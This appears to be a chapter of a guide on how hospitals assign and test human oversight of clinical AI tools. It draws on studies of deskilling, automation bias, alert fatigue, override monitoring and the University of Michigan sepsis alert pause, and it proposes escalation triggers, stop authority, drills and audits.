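A reviewer can reject a wrong output only if they could have done the task themselves, and regular use of AI may weaken that ability. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined 1,443 colonoscopies that experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, before and after the centres introduced it for some procedures. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the change and 22.4% after it.

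The study was not a randomised trial, and other things may have changed over the same months, such as the mix of patients or the number of procedures each doctor performed each day. The result is still worrying because the fall happened within a few months, among doctors who had learned the skill long before.

Morgan, Hashem and colleagues (2023) point out in *'Team-in-the-loop'* that doctors learn to oversee others' work partly by doing that work under supervision. If software takes over the task, trainees may never acquire this skill, and the next generation of consultants may be less able to notice unusual cases or a model whose performance is slipping. The article is a conceptual analysis of clinical oversight in England and Wales and does not measure this effect.

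Skill loss also undermines the fallbacks listed in the matrix. In the constructed example, nurses rely on routine observations and their own judgment when the deterioration alert goes down. A hospital that wrote this entry when it bought the alert should check three years later how many of its night nurses have ever worked a shift without it.

### What a signature proves

El Arab and colleagues conclude from their review of reports on nursing AI that a required signature or attestation documents a checkpoint but does not by itself show that oversight is effective. The human reviewer also needs enough information, time, competence and independence, a view of what the system is doing, and a practical way to interrupt or correct it. In several of the reports, experts scored a system's answers after the event, which El Arab and colleagues distinguish from oversight. Such scoring helps to validate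 a tool, but it gives no one a way to stop a wrong answer from reaching a patient.

One trial in the review shows how a nurse's authority can depend on the software. A chatbot talked to outpatients at a hospital reception, and a nurse stepped in when the software flagged its own answer as uncertain. Among 2,164 patients, those who used the chatbot with nurse support were more satisfied than those who spoke only to nurses (3.91 against 3.39), and ratings of factual accuracy and safety did not differ significantly. But researchers later identified 40 uncertain or potentially harmful responses, six of which the software had failed to flag. A matrix could accurately list the nurse as the reviewer of uncertain answers, even though the nurse was not prompted to review those six.

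El Arab and colleagues also found that researchers often present human review as a safeguard but rarely measure the work it takes. In the study of the pre-procedure telephone system, nurses spent an estimated 8.9 minutes preparing each patient, compared with the 20 minutes that nurses estimated for usual care. The 8.9-minute figure came from the times at which nurses signed reports and excluded gaps of 40 minutes or more. The study had no concurrent comparison group. In a separate trial, an AI interview before the appointment cut specialists' consultations from 4.41 to 3.14 minutes. However, patients also spent 3.51 minutes with the AI, for a total of 6.65 minutes, and the specialists had to read its report.

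In *When AI Becomes Extra Work*, Modi (2026) calls the effort of confirming, acknowledging or rejecting AI outputs "verification work". A clinician who already knows that a patient is deteriorating may still have to open the alert, check the data behind it and record whether she agrees. The article is an opinion piece, but it cites research in which clinicians who received more alerts reported more exhaustion, even though the alerts had become more accurate.

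A human can review an alert only if there is time to do it. Suppose the example alert pages a nurse 60 times in a 12-hour shift, and she needs three minutes each time to open the chart, look at the trend and go to see the patient. Checking every alert properly would take three hours, a quarter of her shift. If her other patients leave her only 30 minutes, she has 30 seconds for each alert, which is enough time to press "reviewed" but not to see the patient.

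The hospital then has three options. It can roster someone for the missing two and a half hours. It can raise the threshold until the alert pages the nurse only ten times a shift, and accept that the alert will miss some patients who are getting worse. Or it can assign the first check to someone with time for it, such as a central team. If it does none of these and still enters "nurse reviews every alert" in the matrix, the nurse will take the blame for reviews she didn't have time to do.

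### Whether oversight rules can do harm

Ben Green argues that requiring people to oversee algorithms can be worse than having no such rule. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that call for this oversight in government. In Green's reading, the evidence suggests that people cannot perform the oversight these policies expect of them. He argues that the policies therefore give officials false confidence and make flawed algorithms look acceptable. They also let the agency and the vendor blame the human overseer when something goes wrong.

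Green wants the burden of proof to fall on the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review. He does not conclude that agencies should remove the human and trust the software.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the means to prevent harm. They treat this largely as a design problem. In their framework, a hospital has to assign oversight deliberately to people with the training and power to intervene, and judge that oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe.

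They also divide oversight into layers, so that it doesn't all depend on one person at the moment of decision. In their example of software that looks for bleeding on head scans, radiologists or emergency doctors review the flags as they appear, a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and clinical safety officers watch for a decline in the model's performance. The senior radiologist and the safety officers can see patterns across hundreds of patients that nobody could detect in a single case.

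Another reply is that teams, rather than lone reviewers, usually oversee decisions in hospitals, as Morgan and colleagues observe. A consultant questions a junior doctor about her reasoning, and several specialists discuss a treatment plan before anyone starts it. These conversations give a team several chances to catch a bad AI output. They work less well when junior staff are reluctant to contradict their seniors, and a team can stop considering other options too early if everyone has seen the same AI recommendation before the meeting.

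Neither reply refutes Green's argument, because neither proves that a particular hospital's reviewers catch errors. The argument's strength probably depends on what the reviewer can see. A nurse can notice something about the patient that is not in the data, such as grey skin. A bed manager sees little beyond the predictor's list, like an official who has only the file that the algorithm has already processed. Green's criticism is therefore more serious for the management rows of a matrix than for most bedside ones.

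His demand for evidence is also easy to adopt, because the evidence can go in the evidence column of the safety case. If that column is blank for a human check, the approver should assume that the check will not stop the tool's errors, and decide whether the tool would still be acceptable.

### Safeguards and the evidence for them

Only a few ways of protecting a reviewer's judgment have good experimental support, and one of the best tested is a warning shown with the advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 preprint, reports a randomised trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious errors that had been inserted deliberately. One group also saw the model's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, a percentage rating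 with a red, amber or green light. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This is encouraging, but the light was based on the average rating of three other language models, so some physicians may have deferred to the light instead of to ChatGPT. If all four models made the same mistake, the light could be green and make the physician more confident than before. The trial also tested the two cues together, so it can't show which one worked.

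#### Recording one's own judgment first

Aghion and Tirole's directors had a problem because they began to investigate only when the report arrived. A clinician can avoid it by forming a view before she sees the AI's output. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that made people think for themselves, for instance by deciding before they saw the AI's suggestion. Among 199 participants, who were not acting as clinicians, these designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a hospital should expect complaints.

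The evidence from physicians is less clear. The physicians in the blood disease study gave an answer before they saw the model's biased response, but this did not reliably protect them from the bias. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* had 42 physicians diagnose 40 cases before and after AI help. Neither study compares physicians who answer first with physicians who see the advice first, which is the comparison a hospital would need.

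The safeguard takes little time if the record is short. In the constructed example, the nurse could enter "worried" or "not worried" with each set of routine observations before the screen shows a low score. A high score would still page her immediately, because hiding it could delay help for a patient in danger.

#### Giving reasons in both directions

Many systems require a reason only when a clinician rejects an output, so accepting one is quicker. Modi reports that in some organisations clinicians feel they must explain more when they ignore AI guidance than when they follow it. Following the guidance can then seem safer than using their own judgment, whatever they think of the software.

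A hospital can remove this imbalance by asking clinicians for the same short reason whether they accept or override the output. The argument for this is based on incentives, not trials. At 15 seconds each, reasons for 60 alerts would take 15 minutes of a shift. For frequent, low-risk outputs, the software could prompt for a reason in a random tenth of cases, or six a shift, as long as the selection doesn't depend on whether the clinician agreed. For rare and serious decisions, such as a chemotherapy dose, asking for a reason every time is worth the effort.

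#### Protected time and freedom from penalties

A real review takes time, but time alone isn't enough. The physicians in Pakistan had an average of twelve and a half minutes for each case, far more than most wards could offer, and the planted errors still lowered the scores of the 22 who received them. Protected time should therefore come with a specific task, such as checking the date of the blood test or examining the patient.

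Hospitals also need a rule against punishing overrides, but it won't help if managers penalise them in other ways. Modi describes organisations that track override rates and display them on compliance dashboards, and recommends that leaders treat questioning an output as normal. A hospital should not set a target for overrides in either direction, because staff will accept bad outputs if managers want a low rate and reject good ones if managers want a high rate as proof of independence.

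#### Planted errors

Airports add fake weapons to the X-ray images that security staff examine, to keep them alert and to see how many they find. A hospital could plant errors in AI outputs in the same way. In the constructed follow-up agent's queue, for example, one draft order in 200 could be for a test that the patient has already had. Trials of planted errors on working wards are hard to find, but the method would measure how many errors reviewers catch even if it didn't make them more attentive.

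The planted errors must never reach a patient. The software should reveal each one as soon as the clinician confirms or rejects it, before any order leaves the queue, and should not plant any in urgent work. Staff should know that tests occur and that nobody will use the results to discipline them. Otherwise, a nurse who discovered the false outputs by accident would have good reason to distrust the real ones.

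#### Practice without AI

The Polish colonoscopy figures suggest that doctors need regular practice without the software, though they don't show how much. Withholding a helpful tool from patients is hard to justify, so old cases are better for this practice. A radiologist could read 20 past scans without AI every month and compare her findings with what turned out to be true. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a related exercise for second-year medical students, who had a lecture on AI's limits and then used a purpose-built application with a chatbot. Starting this early makes sense because students have no earlier skill to fall back on.

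### Measuring whether reviewers catch errors

Hospitals often count overrides because the software records them automatically. A sudden change in the override rate can be a useful warning, but the rate itself doesn't show how well reviewers judge the outputs. For example, two wards might each receive 1,000 outputs from the same tool, 50 of them wrong, and each override 40 (4%). The table assumes that overriding a wrong output leads to the right decision and overriding a correct one leads to a wrong decision.

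| Constructed result | Ward A | Ward B | No review at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 40 (4%) | 40 (4%) | 0 |
| Wrong outputs overridden, out of 50 | 38 (76%) | 5 (10%) | 0 |
| Right outputs overridden, out of 950 | 2 (0.2%) | 35 (3.7%) | 0 |
| Wrong decisions in the end | 14 | 80 | 50 |

On ward A, review cuts the number of wrong decisions from 50 to 14. On ward B, it raises the number to 80, so patients would be better off if staff followed the tool every time. An executive who looked only at the override rate would think the two wards were performing equally well. The hospital has to measure the share of wrong outputs that staff reject separately from the share of right outputs that they reject.

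This requires knowing which outputs were wrong, and patients' outcomes are a poor guide. If the alert fires, a nurse acts and the patient stays well, either the alert was false or the treatment worked. It is more reliable to have an experienced clinician review a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's output or the first reviewer's decision. Reviewing 200 cases from these wards would take ten hours at three minutes a case, and the estimate would still be rough because only about ten of the outputs would be wrong.

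Planted errors give more information for the effort, because the hospital already knows every one is wrong. If staff on a ward caught 15 out of 20, the best estimate of their catch rate would be 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 51% to 91%. That is enough to distinguish one ward from another. Comparing individual nurses would take far more planted errors, and each nurse might see only two a month, so the hospital should report the results by ward and by time of day. A good rate at noon and a poor one at 4 a.m. probably indicates a staffing problem.

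A ward with a poor catch rate needs a different entry in the matrix as well as a reminder to pay attention. For a low-risk task such as booking routine appointments, the accurate entry may be that the software acts alone and a named manager audits 50 bookings a month, so that the approver knows what they are approving. For a serious decision, or one where the law requires effective human oversight, the hospital can't let the software act alone. It would have to reduce the number of outputs, give reviewers more time, or withdraw the tool until a test showed that reviewers could catch its mistakes.

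## When to escalate and who can stop a tool

Before anyone can question or withdraw a tool, someone has to notice a problem and know whom to call. A good escalation trigger therefore includes an observable event, a threshold, a named recipient, a time limit, and a default action if nobody answers. An instruction like "Escalate significant concerns" is too vague, because sensible people disagree about what is significant and it doesn't include a recipient.

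| Constructed tool | Event | Threshold | Who gets the call | Time to respond | Default if nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration alert | Scores stop updating | No new score on a ward for 90 minutes | The IT engineer on call | 15 minutes | The ward relies on routine observations |
| Discharge-date predictor | Listed patients don't go home | Fewer than 12 of the 20 listed patients leave that day | The executive on call | Two hours | The bed office uses the wards' own estimates |
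| Follow-up agent | Test results lie unopened | Five results in one clinic, each unopened for a week | The clinic's lead doctor | Noon the next working day | The agent stops booking for that clinic |

The thresholds are judgments, but a hospital can check how often they would trigger a false alarm. If the predictor's precision is 80% and discharges succeed or fail independently, then on about 1% of days, fewer than 12 of the 20 patients would leave purely by chance. The executive on call would get about four needless calls a year, which seems tolerable.

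The Doncaster trust's policy is worded more loosely. Underwood and Beech tell staff to report any concerns about AI systems to the information governance team, through the data protection officer's mailbox. This suits a privacy question, but email is a poor way to report a failed alert at night, and a nurse's message would reach the clinical safety officer only if that team passed it on.

General guidance seldom supplies thresholds. *AI Governance*, from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, an American non-profit, draws on leaders from ten healthcare organisations. It calls for explicit "go/no-go thresholds" and a clear escalation process but gives no figures. The *Public Health Responsible AI Capability (PH-RAIC) Framework*, a conceptual model for public health agencies, recommends specifying in advance what would trigger retraining or suspension. Setting the threshold early matters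 because the people who chose a tool have a reason to argue for a looser one once the tool is running.

Each escalation trigger should name a role on the rota and give a phone number for it. The inventory template from Watts and colleagues requires the names of individuals rather than positions. That is sensible for the person who answers for a tool's performance over several years, but a trigger that names one individual will fail when that person is asleep or on holiday.

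### Telling the board within 48 hours

Some events must be reported to the board as well as to the person on call. The Osler guide's sample policy lists seven such events and requires management to notify the board within 48 hours of confirming any of them.

| Event | What the hospital still has to settle |
|---|---|
| Patient harm or a near-miss attributable to AI | How serious a near-miss must be |
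| A breach of Ontario's health privacy law involving more than a set number of records | The number, which the guide leaves blank |
| A regulator's inquiry or enforcement action | Nothing |
| Financial exposure above a set amount | The amount, which the guide leaves blank |
| An event likely to attract media coverage | Who judges this |
| Staff using unapproved AI on a systemic scale | How many staff or departments count as systemic |
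| An AI-enabled cyber incident, or a credible threat of one, that could affect safety, operations or privacy | Who decides that a threat is credible |

The simplest choice for the financial blank is the sum above which the chief executive already needs the board's approval. The number of records is harder to set, because one leaked psychiatric file can do more damage than 500 leaked appointment times. A hospital could, for example, set the threshold at 100 records, but at one record if it concerns especially sensitive care.

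The near-miss entry needs a limit too. If nurses rejected 48 of the constructed alert's pages in a month and the hospital counted each as a near-miss, the board would get more than one notice a day about a single tool. A narrower definition would cover only errors that would probably have caused serious harm if uncaught. The words "attributable to AI" could instead lead to too few notices. If a patient collapsed after a low score and a doctor's decision to wait, management could debate for weeks whether the software or the doctor was to blame. It would be better to ask only whether staff used an AI output in the decision.

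The guide's template for the twice-yearly report has another list with the same 48-hour limit but vaguer wording. It includes the failure of a "key control" and a vendor change or outage that alters the hospital's risk profile, without defining either. The guide's table of tiers mentions 48-hour notice only for tiers 2 to 4, but the sample policy covers any AI-related event. The constructed predictor is in tier 1 under the guide's definitions, so if it contributed to patients going home too early, management could interpret the rules as requiring 48-hour notice or not. A hospital should keep one list and apply it to every tier.

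The 48 hours start when management confirms the event, which may be long after a nurse reports it. Suppose a patient with a low score collapses early on a Friday, and the nurse reports it that morning. The quality team reads the report on Monday, the vendor sends its logs on Thursday, and management confirms the following Wednesday that the alert contributed. The directors hear about it that Friday, two weeks after the collapse, and management has still followed the rule. In a 600-bed hospital, the alert would have produced about 200,000 more scores by then.

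It makes sense to do some checking before notifying the board, because directors who received every raw report would soon stop reading them. But the guide's notice template describes the notice as preliminary and puts speed ahead of completeness. A further time limit would allow for both checking and speed. Management could have 72 hours from the first report to confirm the event or rule it out, and if it could do neither, it would tell the board that the question was still open. The directors would then hear of any confirmed event within five days of the report. Legal duties to report an incident have separate deadlines.

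Under the notice template, the board may also decide whether to suspend the tool or keep it running, although the policy leaves the chief executive to manage the incident. A dangerous tool should not stay on while the directors arrange a meeting, so the matrix should state that staff suspend the tool first and the board reviews the suspension later.

### Four failures after launch

Watts and colleagues attribute most failures of AI governance to four problems that appear after a launch, though they give no figures for this. They want each problem to have a named owner, a means of detection and a response, and leave hospitals to work these out. For the constructed alert, the entries could be:

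| Failure | Trigger | Owner | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor changes the model without notice | The version number changes, or any of 50 stored test cases gets a different score | Chief information officer | Restore the old version the same day if possible, and retest the new one before using it |
| The ward's routine drifts | The median time from page to examination exceeds 15 minutes over a month | Chief nurse | Observe several shifts within two weeks, then restore the routine or retest the alert in the new one |
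| Nobody monitors the tool | The monthly monitoring report is a week late | Chief executive | Appoint a new owner within five working days, or pause the alert |
| Staff use the tool beyond its approved scope | Someone opens a score for a child, or from a department that the approval doesn't cover | Senior medical officer | Block that use the same day, and grade it as a new decision if staff want to keep it |

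The stored test cases are old patient records that the hospital runs through the alert every night. A conventional prediction model should give the same record the same score each time, so any difference means that the vendor or the IT department has changed something. A generative model's answers vary even when nothing has changed, so its test would need to allow for some variation. According to *From model failure to system harm*, records of medical software often don't link version updates with later safety events, so the hospital's incident form should have a field for the version number.

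*From Algorithm to Bedside* recommends tracking the number of alerts, override patterns and time to action as well as the model's performance. Accuracy figures alone would not show a change in how staff respond to alerts. For example, nurses can start taking 40 minutes to respond to an alert that is as accurate as ever.

An alert about missing monitoring has to go to someone other than the tool's owner, who may have left. Appointing a successor may not be enough to restore monitoring. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* reports that American and European regulators urge monitoring without specifying how to detect worsening performance, and that many health systems lack the equipment and expertise. The approval should state how many hours a month the owner has for monitoring and who will supply the data.

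### A statistical trigger for overrides

A tool can also get worse because the patients have changed, even if the software and the routine haven't. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites research that found declining performance in 91% of 128 combinations of models and datasets, but warns that this isn't an estimate of how many pathology tools will decline.

Watts and colleagues call overrides a primary monitoring signal and treat consistent overrides as a sign of poor performance or poor training, but they don't specify how many are too many. A control chart, a method from manufacturing, can provide a threshold by showing how much the override rate should vary by chance.

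Suppose the constructed alert sends 400 pages a month on a group of wards, and nurses normally override 12% of them. In this example, an override means that the nurse examines the patient and records that the score is wrong. The standard error, which measures the usual size of chance variation, is:

√(0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.0162, or 1.6 percentage points

Three standard errors are about 4.9 percentage points, so the limits are about 7.1% and 16.9%. Nurses would override 48 pages in an average month, and the trigger would apply at 28 or fewer overrides, or at 68 or more.

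A rate above the upper limit may mean that the alert has become less accurate or that clinicians are getting too many pages. Clinicians accept fewer alerts as notifications repeat, according to *From model failure to system harm*.

An override rate below the lower limit also needs a review. The alert may have improved, perhaps because of a change the vendor didn't mention. But nurses may also have started accepting its pages without checking them, or a redesigned screen may be hiding the override button. To tell these apart, an experienced clinician can independently review a sample of the pages.

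If nothing has changed, a group of wards will cross one of these limits about once in 370 months. With 20 such groups, the hospital would have one false alarm every year and a half. Limits of two standard errors would produce about one a month. At ten hours per investigation, false alarms would then take roughly 120 hours a year instead of fewer than seven. Staff who have investigated a dozen false alarms will probably take less care over the next one.

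Wider limits are slower to catch small changes. If the true override rate rose from 12% to 15%, three-standard-error limits would have a 15% chance of catching it in a given month, compared with 47% for two-standard-error limits. A hospital can use both, and *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends warning thresholds as well as stop thresholds. Crossing two standard errors could prompt someone to spend an hour looking at the data, and crossing three could start a full investigation. Neither should switch the alert off automatically, because the override rate doesn't show what caused the change.

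The calculation also assumes that the pages are independent. One patient with an unusual but harmless heart rhythm could account for 30 overrides, so the hospital should count each patient only once a day. A ward with 40 pages a month would have a lower limit below zero, which it could never cross, so small wards need to combine several months' figures. If nurses were already accepting pages without checking them when the hospital measured the baseline, this will look normal on the chart.

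### How Michigan paused its sepsis alerts

In April 2020, after nurses had reported too many alerts, the University of Michigan paused alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used tool that flags patients who may have sepsis. Its first COVID-19 patient had been hospitalized three to four weeks earlier. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the alerts at hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan's.

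| 24 hospitals combined | Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | Three weeks after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 | Down 35% |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 | Up 43% |
| Share of patients with an alert each day | 9% | 21% | More than doubled |

These figures don't show how large the increase was at Michigan alone. Wong and colleagues also did not evaluate the model's accuracy. The hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. Some of the extra alerts may therefore have been correct, but nurses still had to deal with all of them.

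The tool had performed poorly even before the pandemic. *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, from the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI), describes an evaluation of nearly 40,000 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019. Of the patients with an alert, 12% had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight of them to find one case. Pausing such a tool does less harm than pausing an accurate one.

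The pause followed nurses' reports that the number of alerts felt "untenable", according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike in sepsis alerts*. A preset limit on the share of patients with alerts might have prompted a review slightly earlier. In the second week after the first case, the 24 hospitals had a normal number of alerts, 911 a day, but the share of patients with alerts was 10.6% instead of about 9%. By the third week, it was 15%. For a 1,000-bed hospital, a limit three standard errors above 9% would be about 12%, so an increase like this would have crossed it about a week before Michigan's pause. A monthly check of override rates could easily have missed the increase until later.

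### Who can stop a tool at night

Michigan's nurses raised the alarm, which is a good reason to give frontline staff the power to stop a tool. But a nurse in charge sees only one ward and might silence a useful alert because it is irritating on a busy night. A hospital can address this by matching each person's stop authority to what they can see.

| Constructed stop | Who may do it at night | Whom they tell afterwards | What replaces the tool |
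|---|---|---|---|
| The alert's pages for one patient | The patient's nurse | The nurse in charge, immediately | Observations as often as the nurse in charge decides |
| The alert on one ward | The nurse in charge | The clinical site manager, within 15 minutes | Routine observations, with extra ones for the sickest patients |
| The alert across the hospital | The senior medical officer's deputy on call | Every ward and the executive on call | The same, with extra staff if possible |
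| The predictor | The bed manager on duty | The executive on call, before anyone promises another bed | The wards' own estimates |
| The agent across the hospital | The IT engineer on call, for the chief information officer | Clinic managers, before the clinics open | Booking clerks, from the morning |

The rule against punishing good-faith overrides should cover these stops as well.

Replacing an alert with more frequent observations takes nursing time. On a 28-bed ward, taking observations every two hours instead of every four adds 84 sets over a 12-hour night, or seven hours of work at five minutes per set. Doing this only for the ten sickest patients would take two and a half hours. If the ward can't spare even that, the nurse in charge may reasonably hesitate to stop a bad alert, and the site manager will have to find another nurse.

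Hospitals also need to design the off switch before a tool launches. Bruce (2026), in *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems*, reports that health IT leaders, including Hasan Ahmad of Parkview Health, now do this. A plain on-off switch may not be enough. For the constructed alert, a useful setting would stop the pages but let the software keep scoring in the background, so the hospital has evidence when it considers a restart. The agent might have cancelled a patient's old appointment but not yet booked the new one when someone stops it, so its switch should block new actions and give the clerks a list of unfinished ones.

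### Stopping a good tool or leaving a bad one on

The person at the switch usually can't be sure that the tool is faulty. Let p be the probability that it is, D the harm from leaving a faulty tool on, and S the harm from stopping a sound one. Stopping is the better choice if p × D is greater than (1 − p) × S, which is the same as:

p > S ÷ (S + D)

If the hypothetical agent is stopped overnight, a few patients get their appointments a day late. If leaving a faulty agent on would do 19 times as much harm, stopping it is right whenever the chance of a fault is above 5%. Any clinician who reasonably suspects a fault should be able to stop it.

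The thresholds for stopping can be higher for tools that speed up urgent treatment. Watts and colleagues list software that detects suspected strokes on CT scans and sends the images directly to the on-call stroke team. If stopping it wrongly would do three times as much harm as leaving a faulty version on, the chance of a fault would have to exceed 75% before stopping it is justified. The stroke doctor or radiologist on call should have the authority to stop this tool, because they can arrange for someone to read every new scan immediately. That would reduce the harm of stopping wrongly and make it safer to stop the tool on weaker evidence. These ratios are invented, and a hospital should estimate its own before launch, when nobody is under pressure.

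A mistaken decision to stop a tool can also become permanent if nobody investigates why its performance changed. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, from the US Veterans Health Administration, notes that federal bodies have called for monitoring that explains such changes, partly to avoid "premature decommissioning". If performance changed because the patient population did, an updated model may serve patients better than no model.

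### Restarting and retiring a tool

Restarting a tool should require more evidence than stopping it. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends assessing the effect of any change to the software, equipment or workflow and, where warranted, revalidating the tool before reactivating it. Each update should have a recorded version, a responsible approver and a plan for restoring the previous version. The hospital can consider retraining the model once it has found the cause of the problem, but retraining should not be automatic.

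The reason for stopping the constructed alert could determine who may restart it. After a network fault, the senior medical officer's deputy could do so the same day, once the 50 stored cases produced their usual scores. If the model or the patients had changed, the chief executive would have to approve the restart, after a local retest and with the senior medical officer's endorsement. The person who stopped the alert should get a written explanation, because a nurse who never hears what happened is less likely to speak up again. If nobody has decided after 14 days, the AI committee should recommend either restarting or retiring the alert.

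Many retirements have nothing to do with safety. Bruce (2026), in *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying*, describes health systems dropping tools that patients ignored or that Epic, their records supplier, had made redundant. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* includes a chatbot that a government hospital in Southeast Asia launched in December 2023 and discontinued in February 2025. When there is no emergency, whoever approved the tool can decide to retire it and plan the exit. The same paper proposes a checklist that covers data and connections to other systems, fallbacks and retraining, contracts, communication with staff, and responsibility for safety. For the constructed alert, communication would include telling every ward the date the pages will end, so that nurses don't take the absence of pages to mean their patients are well.

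## Testing, auditing and revising the matrix

A matrix can name the right people but not match what staff do during a night shift. A hospital can check for this by simulating a problem and observing who responds, and by tracing a sample of routine decisions back to whoever made them.

### A drill for each tool

| Constructed drill | Expected path | Time allowed | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
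| The alert pages the nurse in charge at night, and she has agreed not to answer | The software pages the clinical site manager, who sends another nurse to examine the patient | 5 minutes to the second page, 15 minutes to the examination | Nobody reaches the bed in time, or the software keeps paging the same nurse |
| The predictor lists 20 discharges, doctors mark 11 as likely, and 16 patients need beds | The bed manager promises 11 beds and rings the executive on call about the other five patients | 30 minutes to the call, two hours to a decision | Anyone promises a twelfth bed, or presses a doctor to change "uncertain" to "likely" |
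| In a test copy of the system, the agent orders a scan that no clinician has confirmed | The clinician who notices stops the agent for that patient and rings the IT engineer on call, who stops it everywhere | 5 minutes to the call, 15 minutes to the full stop | Staff can't find the number or the switch, or the clerks get no list of unfinished bookings |

Just writing the alert drill shows that the constructed rules cover what a nurse should do when the alert pages her, but not who should be paged if she is with another patient and can't answer. The drill therefore adds a second page, sent to the site manager. A member of staff can play the patient in an empty bed, and an observer should call off the drill if a real patient needs the nurse.

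The bed drill has to put the bed manager under pressure to promise beds that doctors have not cleared. The organiser could play a senior manager who phones about nine people waiting on trolleys and points out that the forecast is usually right. If doctors have cleared only 11 beds when the bed manager promises a twelfth, that promise counts as a failure, even if 17 patients go home the next day.

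The agent drill needs two runs. The first tests whether the software blocks the order, but if it does, staff have nothing to do. For the second, an engineer turns off the block in the test copy so that staff can practise stopping the agent.

Drills are good at finding missing phone numbers and forgotten passwords. They can't show how often staff follow the matrix, partly because people behave better when they suspect a drill and partly because there are too few drills. A hospital that passed ten drills in a row could still have a true failure rate of up to about 26%, at 95% confidence.

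### Tracing who decided

An audit measures how often staff follow the matrix in ordinary work. The auditor takes a random sample of actions, for example from all the bed promises made in March. A sample of signed reviews would miss every decision that nobody recorded. For each action, the auditor checks the times, log-ins and phone records, and speaks to the people involved within a week, while they still remember it.

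A decision matches the matrix if the person named in the matrix made the choice, had the information to make it, and made it before anyone else acted on the AI output. If a doctor marks 20 patients as likely discharges in 40 seconds, the decisions match the matrix on the record, but not once an auditor traces how they were made. Auditors should have no authority over decisions in the rows they audit.

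| Constructed decision | Sampled | Match on the record | Match after tracing | 95% confidence interval after tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response to a high alert score | 40 | 38 | 34 (85%) | 71% to 93% |
| Promise of a bed | 40 | 36 | 22 (55%) | 40% to 69% |
| Order for a follow-up test | 40 | 40 | 37 (93%) | 80% to 97% |

The intervals come from Wilson's method, which suits small samples. A simpler formula gives nearly the same margin of error for the bed promises:

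1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.15, or 15 percentage points

Halving that margin would take four times as many cases, or 160 bed promises. At 15 minutes a case, reviewing the whole sample of 120 takes 30 hours.

According to the records, 95% of the sampled decisions followed the matrix, but tracing them shows that only 78% did. Neither figure describes the hospital as a whole, because the auditor sampled each kind of decision equally and some kinds are much more common than others. If the hospital makes 1,000 alert responses, 500 bed promises and 2,500 test orders a month, weighting the traced results by volume gives 86%, give or take 6 points. The hospital should also report each row of the matrix separately, because the overall figure obscures the problem with bed promises.

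A mismatch can also mean that the table is wrong. Suppose that in 14 of the 18 mismatched bed promises, two ward managers had arranged a swap by phone and the bed manager entered it afterwards. If the swaps were safe, the hospital should probably change the row to allow them. In the other four, the bed manager promised beds that doctors had marked as uncertain, which the rule was meant to prevent.

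Some mismatches are too serious to report only as part of a percentage. If a receptionist used a doctor's log-in to confirm the three mismatched test orders, the chief executive should hear about each one, even though 93% looks like a good result.

### How far hospitals have got

An audit can cover only the tools a hospital knows it has. *Implementing AI in Academic Medicine* (Davis, 2026) reports that 84% of US health systems have an AI committee but only 10% keep an automated inventory of their AI tools. The figures come from a survey by the CHIME Foundation, which is affiliated with an association of healthcare IT executives.

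The original announcement, Censinet's *AI Adoption Survey Reveals Healthcare's Governance Gap And Drive Toward Agentic Usage* (2025), supports a narrower claim, because the 10% were the five of 51 surveyed organisations that used automated product monitoring to detect AI features. A hospital that updated a complete list by hand would not be among them. Even if the 51 were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 4% to 21%. Censinet also sells risk management software to hospitals, so it benefits if they worry about this gap.

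For a matrix, a more useful result from the survey is that only 59% of the organisations had a formal, documented process requiring approval before they used an AI tool. Since 84% had a committee, at least 25% had a committee but no such process.

The best national data come from the American Hospital Association's IT survey, which the US government funds. The association invited the chief executive of every US hospital to take part, and 51% of the non-federal acute care hospitals responded in 2024. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) weights the answers to account for hospitals that didn't respond. It reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI built into their electronic records. Of those hospitals, 79% monitored at least some of their models after launch, but only 58% monitored all or most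 of them. The share that checked all or most of their models for bias rose from 44% to 57% in a year.

A committee or task force for predictive AI was accountable for evaluating the models at 66% of these hospitals, and 74% named more than one accountable body. Chang and colleagues compare this to banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors each check a model. That arrangement works if each body has a different job, but bodies with the same job can each assume that another has done it. The survey had no question about who decides when they disagree. The American Hospital Association (2026) has included AI in its latest questionnaire, so newer national figures should follow.

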